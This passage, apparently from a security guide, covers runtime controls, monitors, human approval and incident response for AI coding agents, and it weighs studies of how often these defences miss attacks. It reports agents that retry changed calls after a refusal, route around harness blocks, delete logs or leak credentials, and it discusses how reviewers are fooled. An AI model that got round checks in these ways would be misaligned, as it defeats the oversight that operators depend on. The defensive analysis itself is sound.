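Suppose the coding agent sometimes encounters a test that fails at random and proposes disabling it. Each proposal is reasonable, and a developer approves it. After the agent has worked on thirty issues, no active test covers the payment code, even though no single call broke a rule and nobody attacked the system.

In an example from Lotfi and colleagues, an agent that schedules mobile network capacity repeatedly lowers the priority of the emergency services' share. Each change passes its local check, but together the changes make the network miss a mandatory recovery time. An attacker can use the same weakness, as in the earlier example of a password published through three correct tool calls. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent copies a credential from a file into a public network record during routine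 maintenance.

A trajectory check evaluates each call together with the calls before it, using the harness's record of what the agent has read, changed and sent. The check on private text in the example policy already works this way, because it depends on which files the agent has opened. The harness could also count disabled tests each month and require the application team's approval after the fifth. It would have to store that count outside the sandbox and keep it between tasks, even though the agent has no memory.

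Rules can also cover the order of calls, such as requiring a backup before a reset. *CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL with temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. Software can then check a plan before any of it runs, but only if the plan is complete.

Someone still has to anticipate the combined harm and write the rule. Lotfi and colleagues argue that trajectory rules should come from the regulations and standards that govern the work, and that existing tools don't derive them reliably. Their paper proposes research directions and reports no experiments. The example company could realistically start with a short list of totals and sequences from its own past incidents.

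### AGATE and AgentWard

Two systems from 2026, AGATE and AgentWard, carry information from one call to the next. AGATE does so with fixed rules. AgentWard, built for the personal agent OpenClaw, combines fixed rules with a model's judgment (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *AGENTWARD*).

| | AGATE | AgentWard |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Checks who authorised a call and where its data came from | Five layers, from loading to execution, that share warnings |
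| Test set | 153 attack records, 63 scenarios under monitoring, 11 ordinary file tasks | Two attack cases |
| Attack success rate | No overall figure | None |
| Effect on legitimate work | Refusals in 6 of the 11 ordinary tasks, no task failure rate | No measurement |
| Untested | Attackers who know the rules, delay per call, contribution of each check | Benchmark attacks, false alarms, contribution of each layer |

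#### AGATE

AGATE accepts an approval only from the operator's settings or the harness's own approval screen, so writing "the user has already agreed" in a document has no effect. Each approval covers one exact set of parameters and, by default, expires after 30 minutes or three uses. AGATE also checks outgoing calls against stored fingerprints of text the agent has read.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues examined twelve scenarios with tools for business tasks such as refunds and mail. The targeted call occurred in all twelve on OpenCode, where AGATE could only record calls, and in two on DeepSeek Harness, where it could refuse them. The two harnesses differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate AGATE's effect. One of the two calls on DeepSeek Harness was the user's legitimate request.

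In the other case, AGATE refused a call related to deleting mail in a simulated mailbox. The agent changed the parameters, and a later deletion request went through. An agent that keeps trying after a refusal is a risk for any control of this kind, so a harness should also count refusals. Anthropic stops Claude Code after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, then hands over to a person or ends the process if nobody is there.

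The eleven ordinary tasks produced eight refusals. Five came from legitimate reuse of text, two from false matches on file names, and only one from a transfer that the configured rule was meant to catch. Because most of a coding agent's work is moving text between files, the example policy compares text only when the agent writes something public.

#### AgentWard

AgentWard's layers inspect components as they load, incoming content, changes to memory, the agent's plan and finally each action. In its first case, an agent loads a skill whose files don't match its description. The mismatch isn't strong enough evidence to block the skill, so the loading layer records a warning. When the agent later plans to read a sensitive file, the planning layer detects that this exceeds the user's task, and the last layer blocks the read. In its second case, the memory layer stops planted text from being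 saved for later sessions.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues chose the cases to show how the layers work together, and they don't claim broad coverage. The cases show that the design can work but not how often it would. Passing warnings on to later layers is still worth copying. If the example company's scanner flagged a skill as possibly unsafe, the harness could block public replies in any task that loads it.

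### Fixed rules and reviewing models

A fixed rule gives the same result for the same call in the same state, so the company can test it and explain a refusal afterwards. But it is hard to write a rule that determines whether "clean up the old branches" covers branches on a shared server. A second model can review the call and try to infer what the user meant, though it may be wrong and its answers may change with a new version.

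Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code combines fixed rules with a reviewing model. The rules allow read-only actions and edits inside the project folder. Everything else goes to the model, which makes a quick yes-or-no decision and reasons at length only if that decision is to block.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve a call, and withholds the results of tool calls because they may contain prompt injections. This means the reviewer can't always tell where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel job 123, for example, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or made it up.

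Anthropic tested this reviewer on three sets of actions.

| Actions | Number | Reviewer's error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by staff | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overreach could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. After later tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and its miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

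Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much less favourable outside test, in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions in 128 ambiguous scenarios. The testers picked hard cases, so this isn't an estimate of everyday performance. In the test, many risky changes never reached the reviewer, because the agent made them by editing files. The first row of the example policy has the same gap, which the developer's review of the proposed change has to cover.

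OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that acts at a different point. The coding agent Codex stays in its sandbox, and a separate agent decides only on requests to go beyond it. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often and that the reviewer approves around 99% of requests. These figures show that the reviewer rarely blocks the agent, but they don't show whether it blocks the right requests.

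In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs ran 720 prompt injection attempts per configuration. GPT-5.6 Sol followed 19.0% of them with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without it, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model and didn't adapt them to Auto-review or auto mode.

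*CT0* (2026) offers a small direct comparison of the two approaches on AgentDojo.

| Guard | Successful attacks, of 64 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 23 |
| First model | 4 | 13 |
| Second model | 2 | 22 |

A guard made of fixed text patterns stopped all 64 attacks, but with it the agent completed only 18 of its 64 tasks while under attack, compared with 42 without a guard. The pattern guard was tested against only two families of attack, and an attacker who knew the patterns could have reworded the text to avoid them. The second model did better on usefulness, but the test was too small to show how much better.

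Model reviewers can also reduce how much work an agent completes, as happened with the first model, and so can other runtime defences. In *AgentCanary* (2026), a defence called Shield reduced unsafe outcomes for the model GLM-5 from 9.4% to 5.0% in one setting, but task success also fell from 96.1% to 85.1%.

Fixed rules suit limits that should hold whatever the user meant, such as which repository the agent may write to, while a reviewing model can handle questions of intent. The example company should therefore apply the rules first and then let the reviewer refuse calls that the rules allow. The reviewer should never be able to permit a call that the rules block, so that its mistakes can't override the policy.

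### Human approval

People are poor at checking a stream of commands, even though they know best what they meant. Anthropic reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' attention also declined, with refusals falling from about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

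Anthropic has a product to promote, and the testers might have taken more care on their own systems. But other evidence points the same way. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of the 105, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request gave them too little information. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its internal users allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything.

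Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are harmless. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. Their reasons may be unrelated to security, but they are evidently reading the plans. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users approved more actions automatically and also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them seem to have moved from checking each command to watching the work as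 a whole.

What an approval request shows the reviewer also matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) proposes showing whether the user could undo the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes linking a request to earlier actions so that the reviewer can see their combined effect. For the reset of a shared database, the screen could show "Erases the test data of three teams; last backup 02:00" with the command underneath.

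Approval still makes sense for rare actions that the company can't undo or that affect other people. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. According to IANS, security leaders advise automating reversible, high-volume tasks and keeping people involved in high-risk ones. ISACA's *RSA 2026 the agent revolution is already here* (2026) lists financial transfers, code deployment and access to sensitive data as examples of high-risk actions, and describes an emerging practice of having a person confirm them with a cryptographic signature.

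The coding agent makes no payments, so its list contains only deleting or resetting data outside the sandbox and merging a change into the product. The company wants wider permissions and new network addresses to go through a new release, not a prompt in the middle of a task. Its release threshold allowed at most one approval request per ten issues, or 20 a day at 200 issues a day. If several people share those requests, each person stays well below the 50 in one session after which Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing. Each approval should cover only the exact call shown on the screen, as in AGATE, so that the agent can't get consent for one deletion and carry out another.

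## Detecting an attack, withdrawing an artifact and recovering

Runtime limits will sometimes fail. The company then has to notice the failure, find out what the agent did, and remove the cause from every machine that has it.

### A worm in about 100 repositories

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes a hijacked coding-assistant session on a developer's workstation at a company that sells online software. The assistant recommended a poisoned package, which put credential-stealing software on the machine. The attacker took GitHub tokens and then released the Shai-Hulud worm, which got into about 100 internal repositories and stole their secrets and the source code of the company's products. Another employee later installed a package that the attacker had poisoned under the company's own name.

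Mandiant recommends checking packages that an assistant suggests against digests and an approved list, keeping long-lived tokens away from extensions, and sending all package downloads through internal repositories. The example company already has similar controls, and two others that would probably have limited the damage.

| What happened | Control | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant recommended a poisoned package | Package proxy with an approved list | Refuses an unknown package |
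| The package led to the theft of GitHub tokens | Credential broker outside the sandbox | Leaves no long-lived token to steal |
| The worm spread to about 100 repositories | Tokens limited to one repository | Confines the worm to that repository |
| An employee installed the company's own poisoned package | Same checks for internal packages as for public ones | May catch the altered version before anyone installs it |

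These judgements are based on a short case study, and nobody has tested them. The Hacker News' *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026) points out that Mandiant doesn't say when the intrusion happened or how the attacker took over the session, so outsiders can't tell what would have stopped the attack at the start. The limit on each token looks most valuable, because it still applies after an attacker controls the session.

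Mandiant doesn't say how long the worm took to spread. An alert when one account wrote to a fifth repository within an hour might have stopped it early, if somebody had been ready to act.

### What to log

A useful log lets an investigator start from a harmful action and find its cause, or start from a bad file and find every action it could have affected. For the push that fixed issue 4127, the coding agent's record could look like this:

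| Question | What the log records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Release number and digest of its manifest | Release 41, 8c2e…17b4 |
| Which artifacts did it load? | Digests in the manifest, plus any package installed during the task | One date library, d30f…6a91 |
| Which credential did it use? | Identifier, permissions and expiry, but not the token itself | Token 88213, one repository, five minutes |
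| Which instructions had it read? | Source and digest of each text in the context | System prompt 23, public issue 4127 |
| What did it do? | Tool, inputs and result | Pushed two files to a new branch |
| What allowed the action? | Policy version and rule, or the person who approved it | Policy 17, rule on pushing branches |

The log shows which texts the model had read before it acted, but not which of them caused the action. To find out, investigators can rerun the same release in a closed environment with one text removed at a time, repeating each variant several times.

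ASD and its partners warn that agents produce large, repetitive logs and recommend storage methods that save space. The example company can store each text once and then refer to it by its digest. The agencies also want agents to have no write access to logs and a person to approve any request to delete them. In one of their scenarios, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent does both.

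Intruders also delete records. On 21 October 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway between programs and language models, through the project's own release pipeline. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the attacker deleted the records of the release run about 14 minutes later. A nightly copy would have come too late, so the company should copy each record to a separate system as soon as it is created.

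Logs also have to go back far enough. *Mandiant's 2026 Threats Report* warns that the common practice of keeping logs for 90 days leaves blind spots, because some intruders stay for over a year. The LiteLLM attacker got in with a key that staff had accidentally published on 27 May. With 90-day logs, a team investigating on 21 October could have looked back only to 23 July, and couldn't have told whether anyone had used the key in the first eight weeks after it was published.

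A model provider's logs cover only part of this. Anthropic offers companies transcripts of their Claude Code sessions, but The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) notes that these omit local configuration, commands that the harness runs automatically, and the use of other vendors' models. The example company has to collect those records from its own harness and launcher.

### Alerts and the authority to stop

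An alert only signals that something may be wrong, so someone needs the authority to decide whether to stop the agent. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to the right test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

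If staff meet both limits, a severe alert leads to a pause within about an hour. On 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. OpenAI has published its goals but no measured response times, so nobody outside the company can tell how often staff meet those goals. It is also building a system that ends a test if nobody answers the page, and tools that can halt every run of a given type at once. A planned protocol will specify who may isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

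A full stop isn't the only possible response. ASD and its partners recommend rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The example company could decide its responses in advance:

| Alert | Automatic response | Who may resume the work |
|---|---|---|
| Something uses a false credential planted in the sandbox | Harness suspends every coding agent, broker issues no more tokens | Security team |
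| Firewall blocks a connection to an unlisted address | Harness suspends the task | Person on call |
| Policy refuses three calls in one task | Harness withdraws write access | Any developer |
| The share of solved issues falls | None, but the platform team gets a ticket | Not applicable |

#### The cost of false alarms

In normal use, coding agents open shells, read credentials and download packages, which looks much like an intrusion. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) analyses about 73,000 alerts from AI tools at many companies. It classes 94.1% as noise, 5.8% as real risks, such as an agent running with its permission checks off, and 0.02% (about 15) as real attacks, or roughly one attack for every 4,700 false alarms. Monthly alerts from AI tools rose by 685% between February and June 2026.

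The data come from one vendor's customers and include only recognised attacks, so the true ratio may be less extreme. Investigating each alert by hand or stopping all agents every time would still be impractical.

If the coding agent handles 200 issues a day, a monitor that wrongly suspends 1% of tasks would cause two false stops daily. At 15 minutes each, they would take half an hour of someone's time. A 10% rate would cause 20 stops and take five hours, and the person on call would probably start resuming tasks without checking them.

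The best way to reduce false alarms is to watch for events that almost never happen in legitimate work. No ordinary task needs a credential planted as a tripwire, so an alert about it deserves a strong response, while an alert for every new shell command would be nearly worthless. OpenAI is adding such tripwires to its research systems.

### What remains after a registry removes a file

When a registry removes a malicious version, it stops supplying new copies, but it can't delete copies already downloaded or cancel credentials that the malware has stolen. Copies may also remain in package proxies, container images and other registries. PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM version at 13:23 UTC, but the affected images on Docker Hub, a registry for containers, stayed available until 14:20.

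An attack may also have spread beyond the original package. On 30 April 2026, the security company Upwind flagged a malicious version of a software kit for the customer-service platform Intercom. That version is no longer on npm, but the attack left behind altered branches, other packages published with stolen tokens, and commands that run when someone opens a project in VS Code or Claude Code.

The time a file spent on the registry is a poor guide to who is safe. After an earlier attack on LiteLLM in March, Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates* said that the two bad versions were live for about 40 minutes. SOCRadar reports that an August analysis found that the exposure began before then. A company that checked only its downloads from those 40 minutes could have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

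### Withdrawing an artifact step by step

Suppose the date library in release 41 turns out to be malicious.

1. Block new pulls. The proxy refuses the library's digest, and the launcher refuses to start any release whose manifest lists it. This takes a minute and is easy to reverse, so the person on call should do it before anyone has confirmed the report.

2. Find every host that holds the digest. The manifests show which releases include the library, the agent's logs show which sandboxes loaded it, and the proxy's log shows which laptops and build servers downloaded it. Searching disks for the digest isn't enough, because it identifies the downloaded archive, which the installer unpacks into many separate files. The team also has to search for other packages that bring in the library. In March, the malicious LiteLLM could arrive through tools such as MLflow and CrewAI, and SOCRadar notes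 that it ran whenever Python started, even if no program used it. The head of the security company Socket told CyberScoop to look as well for unexpected outgoing connections, suspicious changes to lists of package versions, and unusual package releases.

3. Stop the affected agents. The team suspends each sandbox, cuts its network connection, and copies its disk and memory for the investigation. Deleting the sandbox immediately would destroy the evidence.

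4. Revoke the credentials. The team replaces every credential that an affected host could reach, whether or not the log shows that anyone used it. One version of Shai-Hulud searches 469 locations for credentials, including the settings of AI tools, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations* (2026). New credentials should go only to clean machines, or the malware may steal them too.

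5. Rebuild from a known version. The team starts new sandboxes from release 40, once it has confirmed that the bad digest isn't in that release's manifest. Installing a good version over a bad one can leave malicious files behind. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary of the October attack, advises users to delete those files before they reinstall. Software companies face a further risk because they often use their own packages. The response team at Sygnia, a security company, has seen victims whose rebuilt systems could be infected again by packages they had themselves published, as IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) reports. Sygnia advises rebuilding the release pipeline from trusted sources as well.

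6. Check memory and configuration for leftovers. Trent notes that start-up commands can survive the removal of a package because they sit outside it. The coding agent keeps no memory between tasks, but it has pushed branches and proposed changes. A developer reviews everything it produced since it first loaded the library, including changes already merged. An agent with memory should go back to a copy from before that date.

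7. Turn the case into a release test. A harmless package that imitates the behaviour of the bad one can show whether the firewall blocks it, whether the alert reaches a person, and how long the withdrawal takes.

The team stops the agents before revoking credentials because some malware reacts to revocation. Cross (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*, describes an October version of the worm that deletes the user's home directory if someone revokes the stolen GitHub token. Malware in a suspended sandbox can't delete anything. If the team can't find or stop a host within a few minutes, it should usually revoke the credentials anyway, since it can restore files from a backup but can't recover stolen source code.

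The October attack on LiteLLM would be a good scenario for testing release controls. LiteLLM had strengthened its defences after March, yet its own pipeline built and signed the malicious version. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. A few days before the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed that rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release, and the attacker had stolen two engineers' tokens. A routine attempt to publish without the device would have shown that the rule was no longer enforced.

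### A time budget for the coding agent

The company can add up the delays to estimate how long a stolen credential would stay usable. In this example, an attacker tampers with an urgent security fix, for which the company waives its waiting period, and the agent starts using the bad version as soon as it appears. The sandbox still contains a long-lived repository token, against the company's rules. For the time until somebody finds the bad version, the example uses the 1 hour 44 minutes that PyPI took to act in LiteLLM's October case. The other figures are assumptions.

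| Delay | Proxy checks for warnings daily | Proxy checks hourly | Company's own firewall raises an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody or something detects the bad version | 1 h 44 min | 1 h 44 min | 1 min |
| The warning reaches the company's staff | 12 h on average | 30 min on average | 1 min |
| A person answers and decides | 40 min | 40 min | 40 min |
| The team finds and stops affected agents | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
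| The team revokes the token and tests that it fails | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Total | 14 h 54 min | 3 h 24 min | 1 h 12 min |

With daily checks, waiting for the warning takes about 80% of the total time. Hourly checks would save eleven and a half hours, while cutting the last step from 15 minutes to five would save about 1% of the total. With hourly checks, the longest delay is the time outsiders need to find the bad version. The company can shorten that only by detecting the attack on its own. If it does, the person's decision becomes the longest delay.

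The firewall column applies only if the malware tries to contact an unlisted address. If it sends the token out through an approved service, the company must again wait for outsiders to discover the attack.

Attackers may need much less time than any of these totals. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes one group whose agents would have finished long before a company that checks daily revoked its token. The LiteLLM attacker stole two engineers' tokens within about two minutes. For the clearest alerts, the company should therefore let software revoke the token immediately. A false alarm would interrupt some tasks, but at the rates above this would be a minor disruption. The broker's five-minute tokens are better still, because they expire even if nobody notices the attack.

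The last row includes a test because teams can forget to revoke a credential. LiteLLM's staff quickly noticed the key they had published in May, removed it from view and listed it for revocation, but nobody revoked it. The attacker used it 136 days later. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces three stolen GitHub tokens and the malicious release to that key. The company should therefore close an incident only after someone has tried each old credential and seen it fail.

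## Whether several controls work better than one product

The example company now has a package proxy, a launcher that checks digests, harness rules, a firewall, a credential broker and developers who review every change. A vendor might offer to replace most of these with one product. The usual reply is defence in depth, but that phrase covers three separate claims:

- An agent needs controls at several stages of its life.
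- Those controls should fail for different reasons.
- They should come from different suppliers.

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. A company could have a control at every stage and lose them all at once because they all read the same settings file. It could buy scanners from three suppliers that all call the same language model. Or it could buy a firewall and a scanner from one supplier, and the two might share no components.

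### Attacks that a control never sees

The most formal argument for controls at several stages is a theorem in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. The survey, from April 2026, divides an agent into seven layers: the model, its reasoning, its memory, its tools, its communication with other agents, the packages and servers it draws on, and governance. Let Xᵢ stand for everything that a control at layer *i* reads. The theorem has three assumptions:

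- The layers don't overlap.
- The control's alert depends only on Xᵢ.
- The attack changes something in another layer and leaves the distribution of Xᵢ as it would have been anyway.

It follows that

Pr(alert | attack) = Pr(alert | no attack)

The control is no more likely to raise an alarm during the attack than at any other time. For example, the launcher's digest check reads the skill's files. Those files are the same whether or not a stranger has planted an instruction in an issue, so the check can't detect the instruction.

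The proof is sound, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions, since a detector can't respond to something that makes no difference to its input. The survey defends the second assumption by pointing out that most deployed defences read only one kind of data. The third is harder to defend, because an attack must eventually do something harmful, which usually shows up in another layer. For example, a hostile issue arrives as text, but if it works, the agent makes a tool call and perhaps opens a connection. All three of the survey's example attack chains cross at least two layers.

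The survey also concludes that an attacker can, in the worst case, exploit every layer that has no defence, but this conclusion is too strong as a guide to real systems. A firewall that blocks all unlisted addresses can't detect a prompt injection, but it can stop a hijacked agent from sending a file to one of those addresses. The theorem doesn't apply at that point, because the attack has changed the traffic that the firewall inspects. The survey acknowledges that the theorem excludes controls that read several layers, attacks that span layers, and effects that the agent carries from one layer to another.

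The theorem is still useful when a team fills in a coverage matrix. For each attack path, the team should be able to name a control whose input the attack changes. But the theorem doesn't cover failure rates, whether controls fail together, or who should supply the controls.

#### Which control closed which problem

In a small experiment for *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) built four simulated chat services with different controls and ran each of 17 test attacks ten times against every service. The threat categories come from OWASP's list for language model applications, not its separate list for agents. One attack could produce several findings.

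| Problem | No controls | Refusal filter only | Usage limits only | All controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, which gets a model to ignore its rules | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tools available without a login | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leak of the system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited use of resources | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The refusal filter rejects messages that match known attack phrases. The usage limits cap the length of replies, restrict the choice of model and allow five requests a second. The last column shows the results with both of these controls, plus a login for the tools and a filter that removes credentials.

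Only the full set of controls closed every category, which supports having them at several points. The payment-protocol scanner also found more threats with three layers than with one.

The column for usage limits is misleading, though, because those limits don't detect jailbreaks or leaked secrets. The scanner sent its attacks in quick succession and the rate limit cut them off, so the problems disappeared from the results. If the operator later raised the limit for a large customer, the leak would return even though the handling of secrets hadn't changed.

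The refusal filter's zeros were also fragile. Maiorano tested the filter on a larger set of 60 attack prompts and had a language model reword each one five times. The filter blocked four of 20 original jailbreak prompts but only five of their 100 rewordings. Among prompts meant to extract the system prompt, it blocked two of eight originals and none of their 40 rewordings.

Once the testers sent requests slowly enough to avoid the rate limit, the usage limits blocked none of the prompts, original or reworded. Maiorano presents these limits as resistant to rewording, but rewording could not lower a block rate that was already zero. The full set of controls did no better than the refusal filter alone. Both blocked 10% of the original prompts and 2% of the reworded ones, because the additional controls guard other routes. Of the five or six controls an operator might count in this system, only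 the refusal filter protected the model against reworded jailbreaks, and it did so weakly.

These were simple stand-ins for real services, and the design didn't test how the controls affect one another. The counts are therefore weak evidence of rates in production. The method of adding one group of controls at a time is worth reusing.

### The arithmetic of shared faults

Suppose three controls act on the same attack path and miss 20%, 10% and 30% of attacks. If their misses are independent, a miss by one control says nothing about the other two, and the chance that all three miss is

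0.20 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.006

or 0.6%.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks exploit a fault that all three controls share, such as a settings file that each of them reads. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several controls at once. The overall miss rates are still 20%, 10% and 30%. Among the other 95% of attacks, the first control therefore misses (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.95, or 15.8%. The same calculation gives 5.3% for the second and 26.3% for the third. If these remaining misses are independent, the chance that all three controls miss is

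0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158 × 0.053 × 0.263 ≈ 0.052

or 5.2%, almost nine times the earlier figure. Separate tests of the three controls would give identical results in both cases. On their own, the three miss rates show only that the joint rate lies somewhere between zero and 10%, the miss rate of the best control.

The shared fault also changes what is worth buying.

| Change to the three controls | Attacks that pass every control |
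|---|---|
| None | 5.2% |
| Add a fourth that misses 20% and shares the fault | 5.0% |
| Reduce the shared fault from 5% of attacks to 1% | 1.5% |
| Add a fourth that misses 20%, independently of the rest | 1.0% |

Protecting the shared settings file could therefore achieve much more than buying a fourth control with the same weakness.

These figures are for attacks drawn at random from a fixed collection. An attacker who learns about the shared fault will use it every time, and the controls will miss every attack. The 5.2% is therefore a reasonable estimate only for attackers who know nothing about the defences.

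Every added control can also stop legitimate work. If three controls wrongly block 2%, 3% and 5% of tasks, and do so independently, the share of tasks that at least one of them stops is

1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.097

or 9.7%. At 200 issues a day, the coding agent would fail to finish about 19 for no good reason. Overlap is helpful here. If the controls object to the same tasks, the total could be as low as 5%. A company that picks controls because they behave differently should therefore expect more wrongful blocks than one whose controls resemble each other.

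### How often real defences fail together

Measuring how much defences overlap requires running several of them on the same attacks. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, using 1,070 skills that contained hidden harmful material. They counted a failure whenever the agent wrote the harmful code, even if the code never ran.

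Inside Claude Code, the failure rate was 13.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 16.8% for GLM-4.7 and 20.5% for MiniMax-M2.5. If the three models had failed independently, about 0.5% of the skills, or five, would have got past all of them. In fact, 1.6% did, more than three times as many. Some skills were evidently hard for all three models to catch, probably because they looked like routine setup work.

Even so, 1.6% is about an eighth of the best single model's failure rate, and Qu and colleagues sensibly recommend having several models check each skill. But the experiment included no harmless skills, so it could not measure false alarms. If any one of three models can veto a skill, the company has to deal with the false alarms of all three.

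The three models come from different companies, so this is the nearest thing to evidence for using several suppliers. But the study has no comparison group of three models from a single company, so the benefit might come from using different makers or simply from asking three times.

#### The same models in two harnesses

Qu and colleagues also ran each of these models in OpenHands, a harness they describe as relying on the model's own safeguards. Claude Code adds permission checks and limits on file access.

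| Model | Harmful code ran in Claude Code | Harmful code ran in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 10.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 2.4% | 27.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.3% | 25.5% |

Sonnet and GLM looked equally safe in Claude Code but differed greatly in OpenHands. A buyer who tested GLM only in Claude Code would have credited the model with protection that the harness may have provided. The last figure in the table is probably too low, because 64.5% of MiniMax's runs in OpenHands ended in technical errors. The harmful code executed in 72% of the runs without errors.

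The number of harmful skills that Sonnet ran rose from 25 in Claude Code to 115 in OpenHands, which suggests that the harness still adds protection for a well-trained model. Qu and colleagues conclude that it is nearly redundant for such a model, because only five of the skills that Sonnet refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands. But at least 78 of the 115 must have been skills for which Sonnet had also written the harmful code in Claude Code, without running it. A second control is useful in such cases, after the attack has deceived the model.

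The two harnesses differ in many ways, including the instructions they give the model, so the study can't show that permission checks, or any other single feature, caused the gap.

#### Which layer stopped each attack

When an attack fails, an ordinary attack success rate doesn't show whether the model refused or something else stopped it. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) separated these cases by recording all traffic between harness and model during attacks that arrived as messages from another agent. The main experiment ran each combination of three harnesses, five models and three attacks 20 times.

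| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model began and then stopped of its own accord | 124 | 13.8% |
| The harness blocked the action | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

The model fully complied with the attack in 325 runs, and the harness stopped 82 of these, about a quarter. In the logs, Han found one reason why it didn't stop more. After the harness refused an action, the model often tried to get the same result by another route, and the harness didn't guard every route.

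In some combinations of model and harness, the harness blocked every attack attempt that the model complied with. For example, the model Kimi K2.7 Code complied with one attack in all 20 attempts in OpenClaw, but the harness blocked each one. The same attack on the same model succeeded every time in Claude Code.

Even these detailed records can't show whether the model and the harness fail independently. The harness could act only after the model had complied with an attack, so nobody knows how many of the 575 attacks that the model stopped would have got past the harness.

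Overall, attacks succeeded in 12% of runs with the harness Hermes, 24% with OpenClaw and 45% with Claude Code. These figures can't be used to rank the products, because Han designed the attacks to produce a spread of outcomes and Claude Code doesn't natively support the protocol that carried the messages.

Hermes did well partly because it labels each message from another agent as untrusted. With this label, one model refused all 20 attempts at one attack. When Han replaced the label with a neutral one, 12 of 20 attempts succeeded. A similar warning on tool descriptions reduced the success rate of a related attack from 95% to zero.

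The model's apparent resistance thus depended heavily on a line of text from the harness. An update that drops that line would remove a harness feature and also make the model refuse less, so a company that counted the model and the harness as independent controls would overestimate its protection. The size of the effect is uncertain because Han chose the case in which the harnesses differed most, and the attacks didn't adapt to the labels.

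### Controls that interfere with each other

Controls can also break each other. *DEFENSE COMPOSER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 runtime defences against prompt injection, alone and in stacks of up to four. Some mark or filter text, and others restrict the available tools, check proposed calls or clean up the results. Each of the 66 configurations, including the undefended agent, went through 40 ordinary tasks and 240 attacked runs on AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model. Further tests brought the total to 26,222 runs.

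For three of the stacks, the researchers also wrote attacks tailored to the whole stack, ran them 100 times, and then repeated them on an undefended agent.

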